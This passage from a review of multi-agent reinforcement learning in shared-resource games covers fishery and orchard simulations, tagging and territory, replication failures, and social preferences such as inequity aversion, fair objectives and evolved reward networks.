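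Kant-Q has no defence against agents that do not follow it. If one agent always defects during training, the others never see a step in which everybody cooperates. Their estimate of the value of cooperating stays at its random starting value, so whether they cooperate depends on chance. They do not detect or punish the defector.

Trained agents are also easy to exploit. Suppose one of five agents takes 50 tons in the first month while the others take 10 each. This leaves 10 tons, which double to 20. The best common policy is then to catch nothing in the second and third months and 5 tons each in the fourth, after which the lake is full again. If the defector joins the others in this recovery, it gains 40 tons in the first month and loses 25 over the next three, while each of the others loses 25 without any gain. The 5/6 threshold does not prevent this, because it rests on the assumption that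 partners keep taking a tenth of whatever is left, whereas Kant-Q agents stop fishing so that the stock can recover.

### From a lake to an orchard

Discount factors in the fishery and in a spatial game are not directly comparable because they cover different units of time. In the fishery, the discount factor applies to a month, in which the fish left in the lake can double, while in an orchard it applies to a single step. If a resource takes 20 steps to double, a discount factor of 0.99 per step is equivalent to about 0.82 per doubling, just below the 5/6 that five agents would need. If it takes 100 steps, the equivalent is 0.37, so an agent that seems very patient may be too impatient for a slow-growing resource.

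The equations also rely on a short list of states and actions. Kant-Q's fishery has 11 states, and all the agents see the same one. In the 2017 commons game, each agent sees a different part of the map, estimates values with a neural network, and can tag others or guard a territory. "Everybody takes the same action" means little there, since a step forward may lead one agent to an apple and another into a wall. If somebody can describe a particular division of the orchard and calculate its returns, a stability test can show that the division would last once adopted, but not whether deep learners will find it.

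Even in the small fishery, independent learners did not learn restraint, although it was stable. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent in a group of five is patient enough that restraint is its best reply when the others each take a tenth of the stock. After training, the independent Q-learners asked for an average of 48 tons each from a full lake of 100. Cutting their random actions in training from 50% to 10% lowered this only to 43 tons, and the lake still collapsed in the first month.

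## Simulations of selfish learners

In the fishery, independent Q-learners kept emptying the lake even though restraint would have been a stable choice. The selfish learners in the 2017 commons game also stripped their orchard, but the apples came back later in training. Perolat and colleagues concluded that trial and error may sometimes be enough to manage a shared resource, without negotiation or advanced reasoning. Judging that conclusion requires knowing how the apples came back and whether other selfish learners achieve the same.

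### The learners in the 2017 experiment

Each of the 12 agents had its own deep Q-network, with two hidden layers of 32 units each, and learned only from the apples it ate. At the start of training the agents acted entirely at random. The share of random actions then fell at a steady rate to 10%. The discount factor was 0.99 per step.

In the reviews published by NIPS (2017), which accepted the paper, one reviewer thought the network too small to count as "deep" and suspected that a linear approximation would have been enough. That would strengthen the case for trial and error, since it would mean that even very basic learners can keep an orchard alive.

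The paper gives two different beam lengths, and the caption to the main learning curves has the shorter one, 10 squares. The paper also gives two episode lengths, 1,000 steps in the rules and 1,100 in the account of the collapse. The discrepancy in beam length matters more, because a longer beam makes it easier to clear an area of rivals.

Perolat and colleagues first trained a single agent on the smallest map, which one agent can strip of apples. Its return rose steadily, and its final route was close to the best possible. The algorithm can therefore learn to leave apples for later when nobody else will take them. This result is not exactly comparable with the group's, because the 12 agents played on a larger map that one agent cannot strip.

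### Plenty, collapse and recovery

Group training went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naïvety, tragedy and maturity. Apples stayed plentiful for about the first 900 episodes. The agents at first wandered around, eating whatever they came across, and gradually learned to head for the denser patches. Tagging brought them no benefit, and they quickly learned not to do it. The total harvest was close to its highest level in training.

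From about episode 900, the agents were skilled enough to deplete the orchard. Each ate as fast as it could, so the patches had no time to regrow. In a video from the height of this phase, the last apple is gone about 500 steps into the episode. At the low point, the group collected less than half as many apples as it had when its members moved at random.

The harvest began to recover around episode 1,500. When apples were very scarce, agents discovered that tagging a rival left them an apple the rival would otherwise have eaten. They then started tagging in less and less desperate situations. As peace fell, efficiency and sustainability rose, and both ended slightly above their levels before the collapse.

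After thousands of episodes of learning, the group harvested only a little more than it had at the start, when its members moved at random. The recovery mainly made up for the damage that skilled harvesting had caused.

Some of the early abundance also came from the training schedule. An agent that takes most of its actions at random harvests poorly, whatever it has learned. The paper does not give the number of steps over which the random share fell, so readers cannot tell from the learning curves how much of the change came from growing skill and how much from fewer random moves.

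### How tagging saved the apples

If enough agents are in time-outs, the rest can eat freely without exhausting the patches. No agent has to care about the stock, because each one tags others to get more apples for itself and protects the patches as a side effect.

To test this explanation, Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam and trained the agents on the same open map. Sustainability ended up considerably lower, and the agents frequently ran out of apples before the episode ended. The beam was therefore important to the recovery, but the control run does not show exactly how it helped. Tagging can both thin out the whole group and keep rivals away from a particular patch, and disabling the beam removes both effects.

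Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) found separate evidence that the number of harvesters matters. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, they trained selfish agents on Commons Harvest in groups of different sizes. The total harvest was highest with a single agent, although several agents should in principle be able to match it. Groups of two to four kept up good results in all five training runs, while groups of five to seven quickly ate all the apples. This shows that selfish learners can avoid using up the apples if there are few enough of them, but the specific numbers do not carry over to the 2017 game, which has different maps and faster regrowth.

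### Territory and inequality

An agent that can keep others out of part of the orchard has the same reason to preserve it as the sole owner of Gordon's lake. To see whether agents would discover this, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the 12. Over several runs, the lone tagger typically took over a small territory, shot at agents that came near and kept a healthy stock of apples there. The other 11 depleted the rest of the map, so the tagger could collect more than they did from a smaller area. It learned to leave apples unpicked only where no other agent could take them. Lobster fishers have divided up real fishing grounds in a similar way.

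In the next experiment, all 12 agents could tag, and Perolat and colleagues varied how easy it was to close off a region. Equality was lower on the maps where each region had a single entrance. The first agent to learn how to guard a region there could take most of the rewards for a long time. Learning early gave no such advantage on the map with extra entrances or the one without inner walls.

The lead faded on the map where the regions were equally rich but lasted on the map where one was richer than the rest. This is probably because latecomers on the first map could take over a region as good as the leader's, whereas the second map had only one best corner.

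An agent chosen for its early success has probably had some luck, so its lead would tend to shrink even if nothing else changed. The lead that lasted is therefore stronger evidence than the one that faded.

### Who gains from tagging

Perolat and colleagues used Schelling diagrams to compare the returns of agents that tagged others with the beam and agents that did not. After 500 episodes, well before the collapse, each agent that switched from tagging to not tagging lowered the returns of all the others, probably because this left more agents on the map to compete for the same apples.

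By 3,000 episodes, tagging was the dominant strategy, but the group did best when only about half its members tagged. It harvested less if everybody or nobody did. Perolat and colleagues put the peak in average return at seven non-taggers, though one NIPS reviewer thought the plot showed it at six.

Once there were more than five non-taggers, each additional one raised the taggers' returns and lowered those of the other non-taggers. This may be because the taggers had one fewer rival able to tag near their territories, while the non-taggers crowded into the remaining space. The mix with the highest average return is unstable, because each of its seven non-taggers would earn more by starting to tag.

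The diagram covers only the choice between tagging and not tagging. It does not show whether an agent gains by leaving apples uneaten, a choice closer to the one Hardin's herders faced.

### Exclusion or restraint

Perolat and colleagues wrote that their agents had "solved" (their quotation marks) the tragedy of the commons by reducing the number of active harvesters to what the orchard could support. They suggested that managing a commons may take less cognitive sophistication than people usually assume, and pointed out that other organisms also manage commons.

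*Gossip Agents* (2026), which proposes reputation as an alternative, interprets the same result less favourably, attributing sustainability in Harvest to "the exclusion of competing agents" rather than voluntary restraint. Most of the evidence from 2017 fits this interpretation. Peace fell as the harvest recovered, the apples ran out more often without the beam, and the 11 agents that lacked it never organised a sustainable harvest.

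The two explanations overlap, however, because an agent that holds a territory profits from it only if it leaves some apples uneaten. The agents do not seem to have learned to leave apples within reach of others. Disabling the beams of fully trained agents could test this, by showing whether they still spare the last apples in a patch. The control run does not test it, because those agents never had a beam.

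Human communities exclude people too. Törbel kept non-citizens off its pastures, and clear boundaries are one of Ostrom's conditions for lasting success. But the citizens of Törbel limited their own herds under written rules. In the simulation, agents exclude other members of the same group, and no rule protects those they exclude. Perolat and colleagues acknowledge that their agents cannot bargain, build consensus or appeal to an official. For that reason, one reviewer doubted that the model could support any conclusions about human cognition.

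### Resources that nobody can guard

If selfish learners succeed mainly because the beam lets them exclude others, those with no means of exclusion should usually fail. Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues (2020), in *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*, tested such learners on an engineering problem. Four controllers draw water from a shared treatment plant, each through its own valve, to supply sectors such as farming and industry. An open valve lets through 0.025 units of water per step. The plant starts with 0.5 units and gains a fixed amount each step, and the episode ends if it runs dry. At the highest refill rate, 0.1 units, all the valves can stay open permanently. At the lowest, 0.03, each has to stay closed about 70% of the time.

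Pretorius and colleagues compared seven actor-critic algorithms. In one, the controllers learned independently; in three, they shared information such as observations and actions with their neighbours; and in the other three, they also learned to send messages. When controllers were rewarded only for their own supply, they showed very little restraint at any refill rate under most of the algorithms without messages. Under three of these, including independent learning, the four controllers never all held back enough to count as cooperative. Cooperation emerged more easily with messages, but most of the equilibria were still inefficient.

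The study's main results are for controllers that received a tenth of their neighbours' rewards in addition to their own. With these shared rewards, the independent learners held back more as water became scarcer, but they held back much less at the lowest refill rate, when the plant most needed restraint.

The study's definition of cooperation is also lenient. It counts a policy as cooperative if the valve is closed more than 35% of the time. At the refill rate of 0.055 used to compare payoffs, four controllers that closed their valves exactly 35% of the time would use 0.065 units per step and drain the plant in 50 steps, halfway through the 100-step test. Pretorius and colleagues add that some payoff estimates are less reliable because the samples behind them hardly varied.

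Selfish learners did better in a fishery. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, simulated 2 to 64 agents that could not tag each other, talk or see how many fish were left. Each agent knew only how hard it had fished in the previous step and what it had earned. At every step it chose an effort between 0 and 1, and the group caught this fraction of the stock, up to a maximum of 1:

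total effort / (2S)

Here *S* is the level at which the stock settles if nobody fishes. If an amount *x* remains after the catch, it grows to *x*·e^(1 − *x*/*S*) by the next step. A small stock therefore multiplies by about 2.7 per step, and the fish survive if the group always takes less than about 63% of the stock.

The agents learned through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method that keeps each change to the policy small. In one setting, four agents learned to fish at about 40% effort, although full effort would have emptied the fishery in a single step. According to the model's equations, constant effort at this level takes about half the fish per step, keeps the stock at about 60% of *S* and yields about 90% of the largest steady catch. None of these agents could exclude the others, so the low effort was due to restraint rather than exclusion.

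It probably helped that the agents gave future rewards a lot of weight. Their discount factor was 0.99 per step, the same as in the orchard, but a small stock of fish nearly triples in one step, so an agent that leaves a fish in the water benefits much sooner than one that leaves an apple on the tree.

Agents in large groups failed to restrain themselves. With 32 or 64 agents, the fishery survived only if there were so many fish that everyone could fish at full effort without wiping them out. Danassis and colleagues then let the agents see a repeating sequence of numbers that had nothing to do with the fish, much like the days of the week. The rewards stayed the same, so the agents were as selfish as before, but they could now learn to act differently on different "days". In a group of four, two agents fished on the first and third days and the other two on the second and fourth. Two agents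 with a three-day cycle took turns for two days and did not fish on the third.

Averaged across settings, the signal raised the total catch by 258% and widened the range of conditions in which the fishery survived by 46%. Part of the apparent greed in large groups is therefore a failure to coordinate. When every agent fishes at every step, each agent's result depends on what all the others do, which makes it hard to learn how much fishing is too much.

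### Later learners in the orchard

The recovery reported in 2017 has been hard to reproduce in later versions of the apple-harvesting game. In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues used PPO to train groups of seven agents, either on each agent's own reward or on the group's total. The table gives the average return and the number of apples left on each map.

| Map | Return, own reward | Return, group reward | Apples left, own reward | Apples left, group reward |
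|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 67 | 420 | 0.9 | 23.7 |
| Closed | 71 | 338 | 1.7 | 17.6 |
| Partnership | 69 | 342 | 1.4 | 17.8 |

The selfish agents' returns had a standard deviation of only 0 or 1 between runs, which suggests that they did much the same thing every time, probably eating the apples they started with and few others. The result for the closed map is surprising because each of its two rooms has a single entrance, which an agent could have guarded as the 2017 taggers did.

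The slower regrowth under these rules may be part of the reason, because an agent gains little by capturing a nearly empty room. The agents in these runs also shared one policy network, which might have made it harder for any of them to specialise as a guard. But Guo and colleagues found almost identical learning curves when each agent had its own network.

Other actor-critic learners have also failed to harvest sustainably. Agapiou and colleagues report this for the self-interested agents they trained on the open map. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, the total reward of independent learners in Harvest rose quickly to a peak and then settled at a much lower level, with hardly any apples left at the end of an episode. This pattern resembles the first two phases in the 2017 study, but the third did not follow. Equality among these learners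 was high throughout, so they shared the smaller harvest fairly evenly.

Mohamed and colleagues used a beam that fines its target instead of removing it. In eight runs, their seven selfish PPO agents ate the apples early. Agents in the same study that also valued the others' outcomes collected about twice as much and ate their apples four times as late on average. The selfish agents' failure fits the idea that time-outs saved the 2017 orchard by removing harvesters, though the two studies also used different learning algorithms.

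As a control in the same study, Mohamed and colleagues trained agents that ignored the others and had only their own reward rescaled. These agents achieved the highest Nash welfare in Commons Harvest. A numerical setting such as reward scale can therefore change how a selfish group fares, so a poor result from one configuration does not show that every selfish learner would do as badly.

### The replication

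In 2026, Caftory and colleagues directly replicated the 2017 experiment. Agents using a deep Q-network showed the same collapse and then gradual recovery, but agents using PPO overharvested and never recovered under any settings or training length the researchers tried.

The claim that selfish learners can recover from the tragedy in this game therefore rests on results from one algorithm. Perolat and colleagues do not state how many runs their learning curves average, although a reviewer asked them to. The successful replication is a single run, so it shows that the recovery can happen again but not how often.

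Caftory and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in how the algorithms use past experience. A deep Q-network stores earlier steps and keeps learning from them, whereas PPO learns only from its latest play. Once all the PPO agents are greedy, their new experience comes only from stripped orchards, so they have no examples of anything better to learn from. The researchers did not test this explanation, and the fishery study counts against it as a general rule. In that study, PPO succeeded in many settings, while deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which also learns from stored experience, never produced a sustainable harvest. Danassis and colleagues suspect that PPO did better because its small policy changes avoid sudden disasters.

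Random actions could be another reason. Even after the 2017 Q-learners had learned that tagging was useless, they still fired the beam at random now and then, so they could learn when scarcity made tagging worthwhile. A PPO agent that learns not to tag while apples are plentiful can reduce its probability of firing almost to zero, and may then rarely fire once apples are scarce. Forcing PPO agents to take a tenth of their actions at random would test this.

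## Simulations of agents that care about others' rewards

A selfish learner holds back only when restraint raises its own harvest. Researchers can change this by adding a social preference, a term in the agent's reward that depends on how the other agents are doing. The game stays the same, but the agent now learns to maximise

uᵢ = rᵢ + Fᵢ

where *rᵢ* is agent *i*'s reward from the game and *Fᵢ* is the social term. The agent doesn't have to reason about anybody's welfare. Actions that tend to raise *uᵢ* become more likely, just as actions that lead to apples do in a selfish learner.

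### Weighing others' rewards against one's own

Social value orientation, an idea from social psychology, sets the balance between an agent's own reward and the others' with an angle φ:

uᵢ = cos φ × rᵢ + sin φ × (average reward of the others)

At 0° an agent values only its own reward, at 45° it weights both terms equally, and at 90° it values only what the others get. Reward exchange reaches a similar result by moving rewards around. Each agent keeps a share *s* of its reward and passes the rest to the others in equal parts, so that

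uᵢ = s × rᵢ + (1 − s) × (average reward of the others)

Keeping half is equivalent to an angle of 45°. Keeping 1/*N* is equivalent to learning from the group's total reward.

For the ten herders, one more cow raises its owner's payoff by 0.8 and lowers each of the others' payoffs by 0.2. Under reward exchange, the owner values the cow at 0.8*s* − 0.2(1 − *s*), or *s* − 0.2, where *s* is the share of their own payoff that herders keep. Herders who keep less than a fifth therefore have no reason to add a cow.

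More concern for others does not always produce a better harvest. On the open Commons Harvest map in SocialJax, Guo and colleagues' agents did far better when they learned from the group's total reward than when they learned selfishly. For seven agents, learning from the total corresponds to an angle of about 81°. At 90°, where agents gained nothing from their own eating, the return was more than a third lower than with the group's total.

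In SocialJax's version of Cleanup, agents that exchanged part of their rewards earned almost twice as much as agents that learned from the group's total reward. Noise in the total may explain the difference. In a group of seven, most of the total comes from apples that the six agents other than the learner eat, often for reasons unrelated to what the learner has just done. Hughes and colleagues warn that this problem grows with group size.

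### Inequity aversion

In 2018, Hughes and colleagues gave learning agents a preference that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999 to explain why many people dislike unequal outcomes, even when they come out ahead:

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

The weight α sets the penalty an agent receives for earning less reward than others, and β sets the penalty for earning more. Hughes and colleagues compare the two to envy and guilt.

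The quantities being compared, *eᵢ* and *eⱼ*, are running totals of past rewards that fade over time:

eᵢ(t) = γλ × eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ is another number between 0 and 1. If γλ is 0.975, an apple counts about half as much after 27 steps. The fading total is necessary because two agents that eat equally often rarely eat at the same step, so comparing single rewards would almost always make them look unequal.

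Hughes and colleagues got their best results with α at 5 and β at 0.05. Suppose an agent in a group of five has a running total of 2, while one of the others has 6 and the remaining three have 0. The agent loses 5/4 × 4 = 5 points per step for being behind the leader, and only 0.075 for being ahead of the other three. If it gives up 1 point to fine the leader, the leader loses 50 and the agent's 5-point penalty ends immediately. An agent that dislikes being behind therefore has a strong reason to fine whoever is eating the most.

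The weight of 0.05 has a large effect because an apple stays in the running total for many steps. With γλ at 0.975, an agent that is ahead of everyone loses 0.05 points in the step when it eats an apple, and slightly less in each step after that. Before discounting, these losses add up to 2 points, twice what the apple is worth, so the agent does better by helping the others catch up.

### What each aversion did in 2018

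Hughes and colleagues tested the two aversions separately in groups of five actor-critic learners. Selfish agents did badly in both Harvest and Cleanup.

In Cleanup, groups whose agents disliked being ahead earned a high return, and two of the five agents consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. Cleaning gives the others more to eat, so an agent can quickly discover that cleaning reduces its lead. Dislike of being behind did not help, because fining free-riders does not make cleaning any more attractive.

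In Harvest the pattern was reversed. Dislike of being ahead only slightly improved total return, apples eaten and sustainability, because an agent's lead depends on the layout of the apples and is an unreliable sign of when to hold back. Dislike of being behind helped much more, even when only one of the five agents had it. That agent fined the others for overharvesting until they learned to hold back. The group ate many more apples but lost a large amount of reward to fines.

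In Harvest, one agent that dislikes being behind can be enough to sustain cooperation, because its fines change the incentives of every agent they might hit. Hughes and colleagues found that most of the group had to dislike being ahead before cooperation lasted, since that dislike changes only the incentives of the agent that has it. They describe such agents as "quite exploitable".

Hughes and colleagues also tested a delayed social term, and the benefit disappeared in both games. They conclude that inequity aversion helps with credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier action caused a later result. An agent that strips a patch gets ahead of the others at once, though the damage comes much later, so the social term arrives while the agent can still connect it to the action. The test confirms that timing matters, but it is weaker evidence for the rest of the explanation,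 because any signal is harder to learn from when it arrives late.

### Estimating what others get

Hughes and colleagues' agents could see everyone's running reward totals. In practice, people can see a neighbour's catch but not how rewarding the neighbour finds it. In October 2026, Mohamed and colleagues tested whether agents could do without this information, using what they call self-referenced preferences.

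Each agent trains a model to predict its own reward from what it saw, what it did and what it saw next. It then applies the model to another agent's observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in that agent's place. These estimates replace the other agents' true rewards in an ordinary social preference. Unlike Hughes and colleagues' agents, these agents don't need to know the others' rewards, but during training they receive everything the others see and do, which is much more information.

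Mohamed and colleagues either used the estimates in the social term and added it to the reward, or left the reward unchanged and used the estimates to adjust how strongly each action was reinforced. Some agents also had a look-ahead, which counts the rewards another agent can expect from its current position. Without it, an agent that has just cleaned the river seems far behind in rewards, even though apples will soon grow for it.

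The researchers tuned the settings on three training runs and then did eight new ones. The table shows averages over these eight for five agents in Cleanup and seven in a version of Commons Harvest with fines. Benevolent agents gain when the other agents' average reward rises. The version with estimates uses them to adjust reinforcement. The inequity-averse version with estimates includes them in the reward instead, and it also has the look-ahead.

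| Agents | Cleanup: total return | Cleanup: lowest return | Harvest: total return | Harvest: lowest return | Harvest: Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 | 30 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 | 6 |
| Benevolent, estimates | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 | 36 |
| Social value orientation, true rewards | 1,405 | 5 | 744 | 3 | 27 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 | 0 |
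| Inequity-averse, estimates | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 | 15 |

In Cleanup, benevolent agents that knew the others' true rewards had the highest total, but the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest ate nothing. Inequity-averse agents that used estimates of the others' rewards had a total 12% lower, but shared the apples and the cleaning almost evenly.

The inequity-averse agents with estimates of each other's rewards had the look-ahead, while those with true rewards did not. The look-ahead roughly doubled the total return of the agents with estimates, so without it they did worse than the agents with true rewards. The results therefore don't show that agents are better off not knowing each other's rewards.

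### Fines, monopolies and a control in Commons Harvest

The total of −1,935 appears to contradict the 2018 finding that inequity aversion helps agents succeed in Harvest. Mohamed and colleagues report that these agents almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. Most of the loss seems to come from a single run, because the 95% interval of ±4,576 is what eight runs would give if seven ended near 0 and one near −15,500. At 51 points per fine, a loss of that size would take about 300 fines per episode.

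Benevolent agents instead produced a monopoly. With true rewards, one of the seven agents took about 560 of the group's 657 points. If the other six shared the rest evenly, equality would be about 0.3. Benevolent agents accept this because an apple raises their reward no matter which agent eats it.

The control agents with a rescaled reward and no concern for others had a Nash welfare of 42, the highest of any group in the table. Their total return was 302 and their poorest agent earned 31, both higher than for the ordinary selfish agents. Part of any improvement over selfish learners may therefore come from the size of the reward signal rather than from caring about others, so Mohamed and colleagues do not treat high Nash welfare in this game as evidence of cooperation.

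Some of the gains were also fragile. In Commons Harvest, groups of nine had negative totals under every social preference in the table, ranging from −1,720 to −12,818.

The main results also come from agents that see the whole map. When Mohamed and colleagues restricted the view to a 15-by-15 window, the inequity-averse agents that used reward estimates earned nothing in Cleanup. Their estimates were still accurate, with a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards. They failed because the look-ahead calculated other agents' prospects from parts of the map that the agent had not learned to value. Benevolent agents that used reward estimates still earned about 1,280.

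In Escape Room, a simpler game, three of five agents must lose 1 point each to pull a lever so that the other two can leave and collect 10 each. Several groups learned to earn the maximum total of 17, but the same three agents pulled the lever every time. Mohamed and colleagues then gave agents a ledger of past returns that reduced the gains of those that had been ahead. Each of the five agents now got to leave in some episodes, but the total fell by about a quarter because they had no way to agree on who should pull the lever next.

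### Combining altruism and fairness

An altruistic agent may give up too much, and an inequity-averse one may be content if everybody is equally poor. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* combines the two motives in a formula that, for two agents with positive returns, is

u = (w × R_self^ρ + (1 − w) × R_other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight *w* sets how selfish the agent is, and ρ sets how much it cares about equality. When ρ is 1, the formula is a weighted average, and lower values of ρ favour equal returns.

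With *w* at 0.3, as in the experiments, an agent using the plain average would prefer 0 for itself and 40 for its partner (a score of 28) to 20 for each (a score of 20). With ρ at 0.2, the first outcome scores 6.7 and the second still scores 20, so the fairness term stops an altruist from sacrificing everything. The agents apply the formula to the returns that follow an action, whereas inequity aversion compares rewards already received.

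The paper appeared in 2026 but has a 2022 conference heading. Its experiments trained pairs of agents, with ten runs per method in a hard version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam fails half the time. Its equality measure ranges from 0 to 1.

| Agents | Efficiency | Equality | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 9 of 10 |
| Group's average reward | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 of 10 |
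| Selfish | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.14 | 0.60 | 2 of 10 |

The agents trained on the group's average reward cleaned nearly as often as the altruistic and fair ones, but in every run one agent did all the cleaning while the other harvested. The combined preference produced about 60% more reward for the same amount of cleaning, so dividing the work seems to have made it more productive.

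In Harvest, the combined preference again had the highest efficiency, 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the group's average reward, 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for inequity-averse ones. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance could account for much of the difference. Equality was at least 0.88 for every method, so the fairness term had little inequality to correct. Changing ρ made almost no difference except at an extreme value, while more altruism prevented the harvest from declining during training.

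### Learning from a fair objective

Another approach builds fairness into the objective itself by taking logarithms. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, have each agent maximise

log Vᵢ + a × Σⱼ log Vⱼ

where *V* is an agent's expected discounted return, the sum covers the other agents and *a* is the level of altruism. When *a* is 1, all the agents pursue the same objective, which ranks outcomes by the product of their expected returns, as Nash welfare does.

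The logarithm also lowers the amount of altruism needed to make cooperation stable. In one example of a prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. A player who adds *a* times the other's payoff to its own will not defect against a cooperator if *a* is at least 0.5. With logarithms, about 0.26 is enough, because the cooperator's loss from 3 to 1 becomes larger relative to the defector's gain from 3 to 4. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium at that level, so the players also need to expect cooperation from each other.

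Xu and colleagues tested seven agents in Cleanup with *a* at 1. The group ate about 120 apples per episode, compared with about 40 for agents trained on the plain total. In the second group, only two agents learned to harvest, and equality was about 0.2. In a separate comparison of altruism levels, all groups with the logarithmic objective had equality between 0.8 and 0.95. The largest harvest came with *a* at 0.7, and full altruism did worst.

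The threefold advantage probably overstates the value of fairness. Training lasted only 300,000 steps, in episodes of 100 steps, and the paper notes that apples regrew too quickly for seven agents to create real scarcity. In the later study of alpha-fair welfare, Xu and colleagues compared fair objectives with more sophisticated learners trained on total reward. The fair agents shared more evenly, but they harvested only slightly more in Harvest and had a minimal advantage in Cleanup. By the end of training, the orchard in Harvest lasted the full 500 steps of each episode.

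Training became unstable when the objective put a lot of weight on the poorest agent. If that agent was poor because it had not yet learned to play, the whole group's learning depended on its erratic progress.

### Peer incentives when rewards change

Most of these preferences have weights that researchers tune for a particular game, and the right weights may change if the rewards do. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* therefore replaces fixed weights with reward transfers between neighbours that depend on the difference in their rewards.

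An agent whose last step went at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own average reward and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward. Each neighbour takes the lowest difference it has calculated and subtracts it from its own reward.

The paper's example is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives both players −1, mutual defection gives both −2, and a lone defector gets 0 while the cooperator gets −3. Suppose only the defector did as well as it expected and each player's average equals its latest reward. The difference is −3 − 0 = −3, so the exchange swaps their payoffs, leaving the defector with −3 and the cooperator with 0. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the other player does. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every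 reward by a positive constant, does not change this.

In the experiment on this game, agents using the exchange cooperated both before and after a uniform rescaling of the payoffs. Agents that learned how much to reward each other for cooperating managed to cooperate only with the original payoffs. Inequity-averse agents failed to cooperate in either case.

However, we can learn little about changing rewards from the failure of inequity aversion. In a single round, defecting against a cooperator gains 1 point and puts the defector 3 points ahead, so defecting is no longer worthwhile once β exceeds 1/3. Rescaling the payoffs multiplies both numbers by the same factor, so it doesn't change this threshold. Failure with both sets of payoffs therefore suggests that the weights were unsuitable. A separate weakness of inequity aversion here is that mutual defection remains an equilibrium at any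 weights.

### Differences between the experiments

The studies differ so much in design that their scores cannot show which preference is best.

| Study | Agents | Training runs | What agents learn about the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 5 | not stated | smoothed rewards at every step |
| *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference* | 2 in the main tests | 10 in Cleanup, 1 in Harvest | rewards |
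| Xu and colleagues, logarithmic objective | 7 | not stated | expected returns, during training |
| Mohamed and colleagues | 5 in Cleanup, 7 in Harvest | 8 | observations and actions, during training |

Group size may matter most. With two agents, each one's behaviour has a large and visible effect on the other's return, which makes a social term easier to learn from. The collapse in Mohamed and colleagues' groups of nine shows that a good result in a small group may not carry over to a slightly larger one. The number of runs also matters, since one run out of eight turned an average near zero into −1,935. In both papers on fair objectives, the shaded bands around the learning curves show the range within a moving window, so they do not show how much separate training runs differed.

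### Whether the solution is already in the reward

One could object that none of these agents solves a social dilemma, because their designers have removed it. Herders who keep less than a fifth of their payoff, for example, no longer face a conflict. Hughes and colleagues make a similar objection to training agents on the group's total reward, which they say assumes away the question of how altruism emerges in individuals. They defend inequity aversion as a trait that experiments have found in many people, and their formula for it doesn't refer to features of particular games, such as apples, patches or rivers.

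Changing the reward did not by itself determine what the agents learned. Agents rewarded for the group's total ate only 40 apples in one version of Cleanup. Inequity aversion improved results in Harvest in 2018 but made them much worse in 2026. Delaying the social part of the reward removed its benefit, even though the agents' preferences stayed the same. Agents rewarded for a good group outcome still have to learn which actions produce it and how to divide the work, and these experiments test whether they can.

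The objection applies more strongly to the choice of weights. Mohamed and colleagues compared 108 candidate settings for Cleanup with five agents and 40 for Commons Harvest, and picked those with the best total return or Nash welfare. Testing the chosen settings on new runs guards against lucky picks, but the designers still selected preferences because they produced the desired outcome in that game. The results therefore show what a group can achieve once its members have suitable preferences, but not how they would acquire them.

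Someone who owns all the agents can set their rewards. If the agents have separate owners, each owner has a reason to send a selfish agent into a group whose members dislike getting more reward than others, and to let another owner's agent give up reward to impose fines in Harvest. Under those conditions, a preference could spread only if the agents that have it do well themselves. Researchers can test this by letting preferences evolve.

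## Simulations of agents that evolve

A simulation of evolution copies the programs that do well, with small random changes, and discards those that do badly. A motive such as concern for others lasts only if the programs that have it leave enough copies. Researchers have studied shared resources with three kinds of evolutionary simulation. In one, agents learn by reinforcement, and evolution changes only the motives they learn from. In another, the agents don't learn during their lives, and evolution changes the weights of their neural networks after each round of episodes. The third kind has no episodes or scores. Agents are born, eat, reproduce and die in a world that never resets.

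### Evolving a reward network

Wang and colleagues let evolution find the social preferences that Hughes and colleagues had set by hand as inequity aversion. Their agents played Harvest and Cleanup in groups of five. Each agent learned from its own reward plus a social term, which came from a very small neural network called a reward network:

u = v₁ × max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂ × max(0, w₂·f + b₂)

Here *f* is a list of five numbers, one for each player, with the agent's own number first. The weights w₁ and w₂ have five numbers each, and the whole network has only 14 numbers that can evolve. If w₁ is positive for the other players and negative for the agent itself, for example, the first half of the formula measures how far the agent has fallen behind, and a negative v₁ turns this into something like envy.

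In the retrospective version, *f* contains a running total of each player's recent rewards, which fades by 2.5% per step. In the prospective version, it contains the future rewards each player expects.

Learning and evolution ran at different speeds:

1. The system drew five agents from a population of 50 and put them into one of 500 copies of the game running in parallel.
2. The agents played for 1,000 steps, and their policies learned from the combined reward.
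3. The system updated each agent's fitness, a moving average of its returns over roughly the last thousand episodes. Fitness counted apples and fines but not the social term, so an agent could not raise its score by evolving a generous bonus for itself.
4. After at least 4 million steps of play, the system began to copy successful agents, with small random changes to their reward networks and learning rates.

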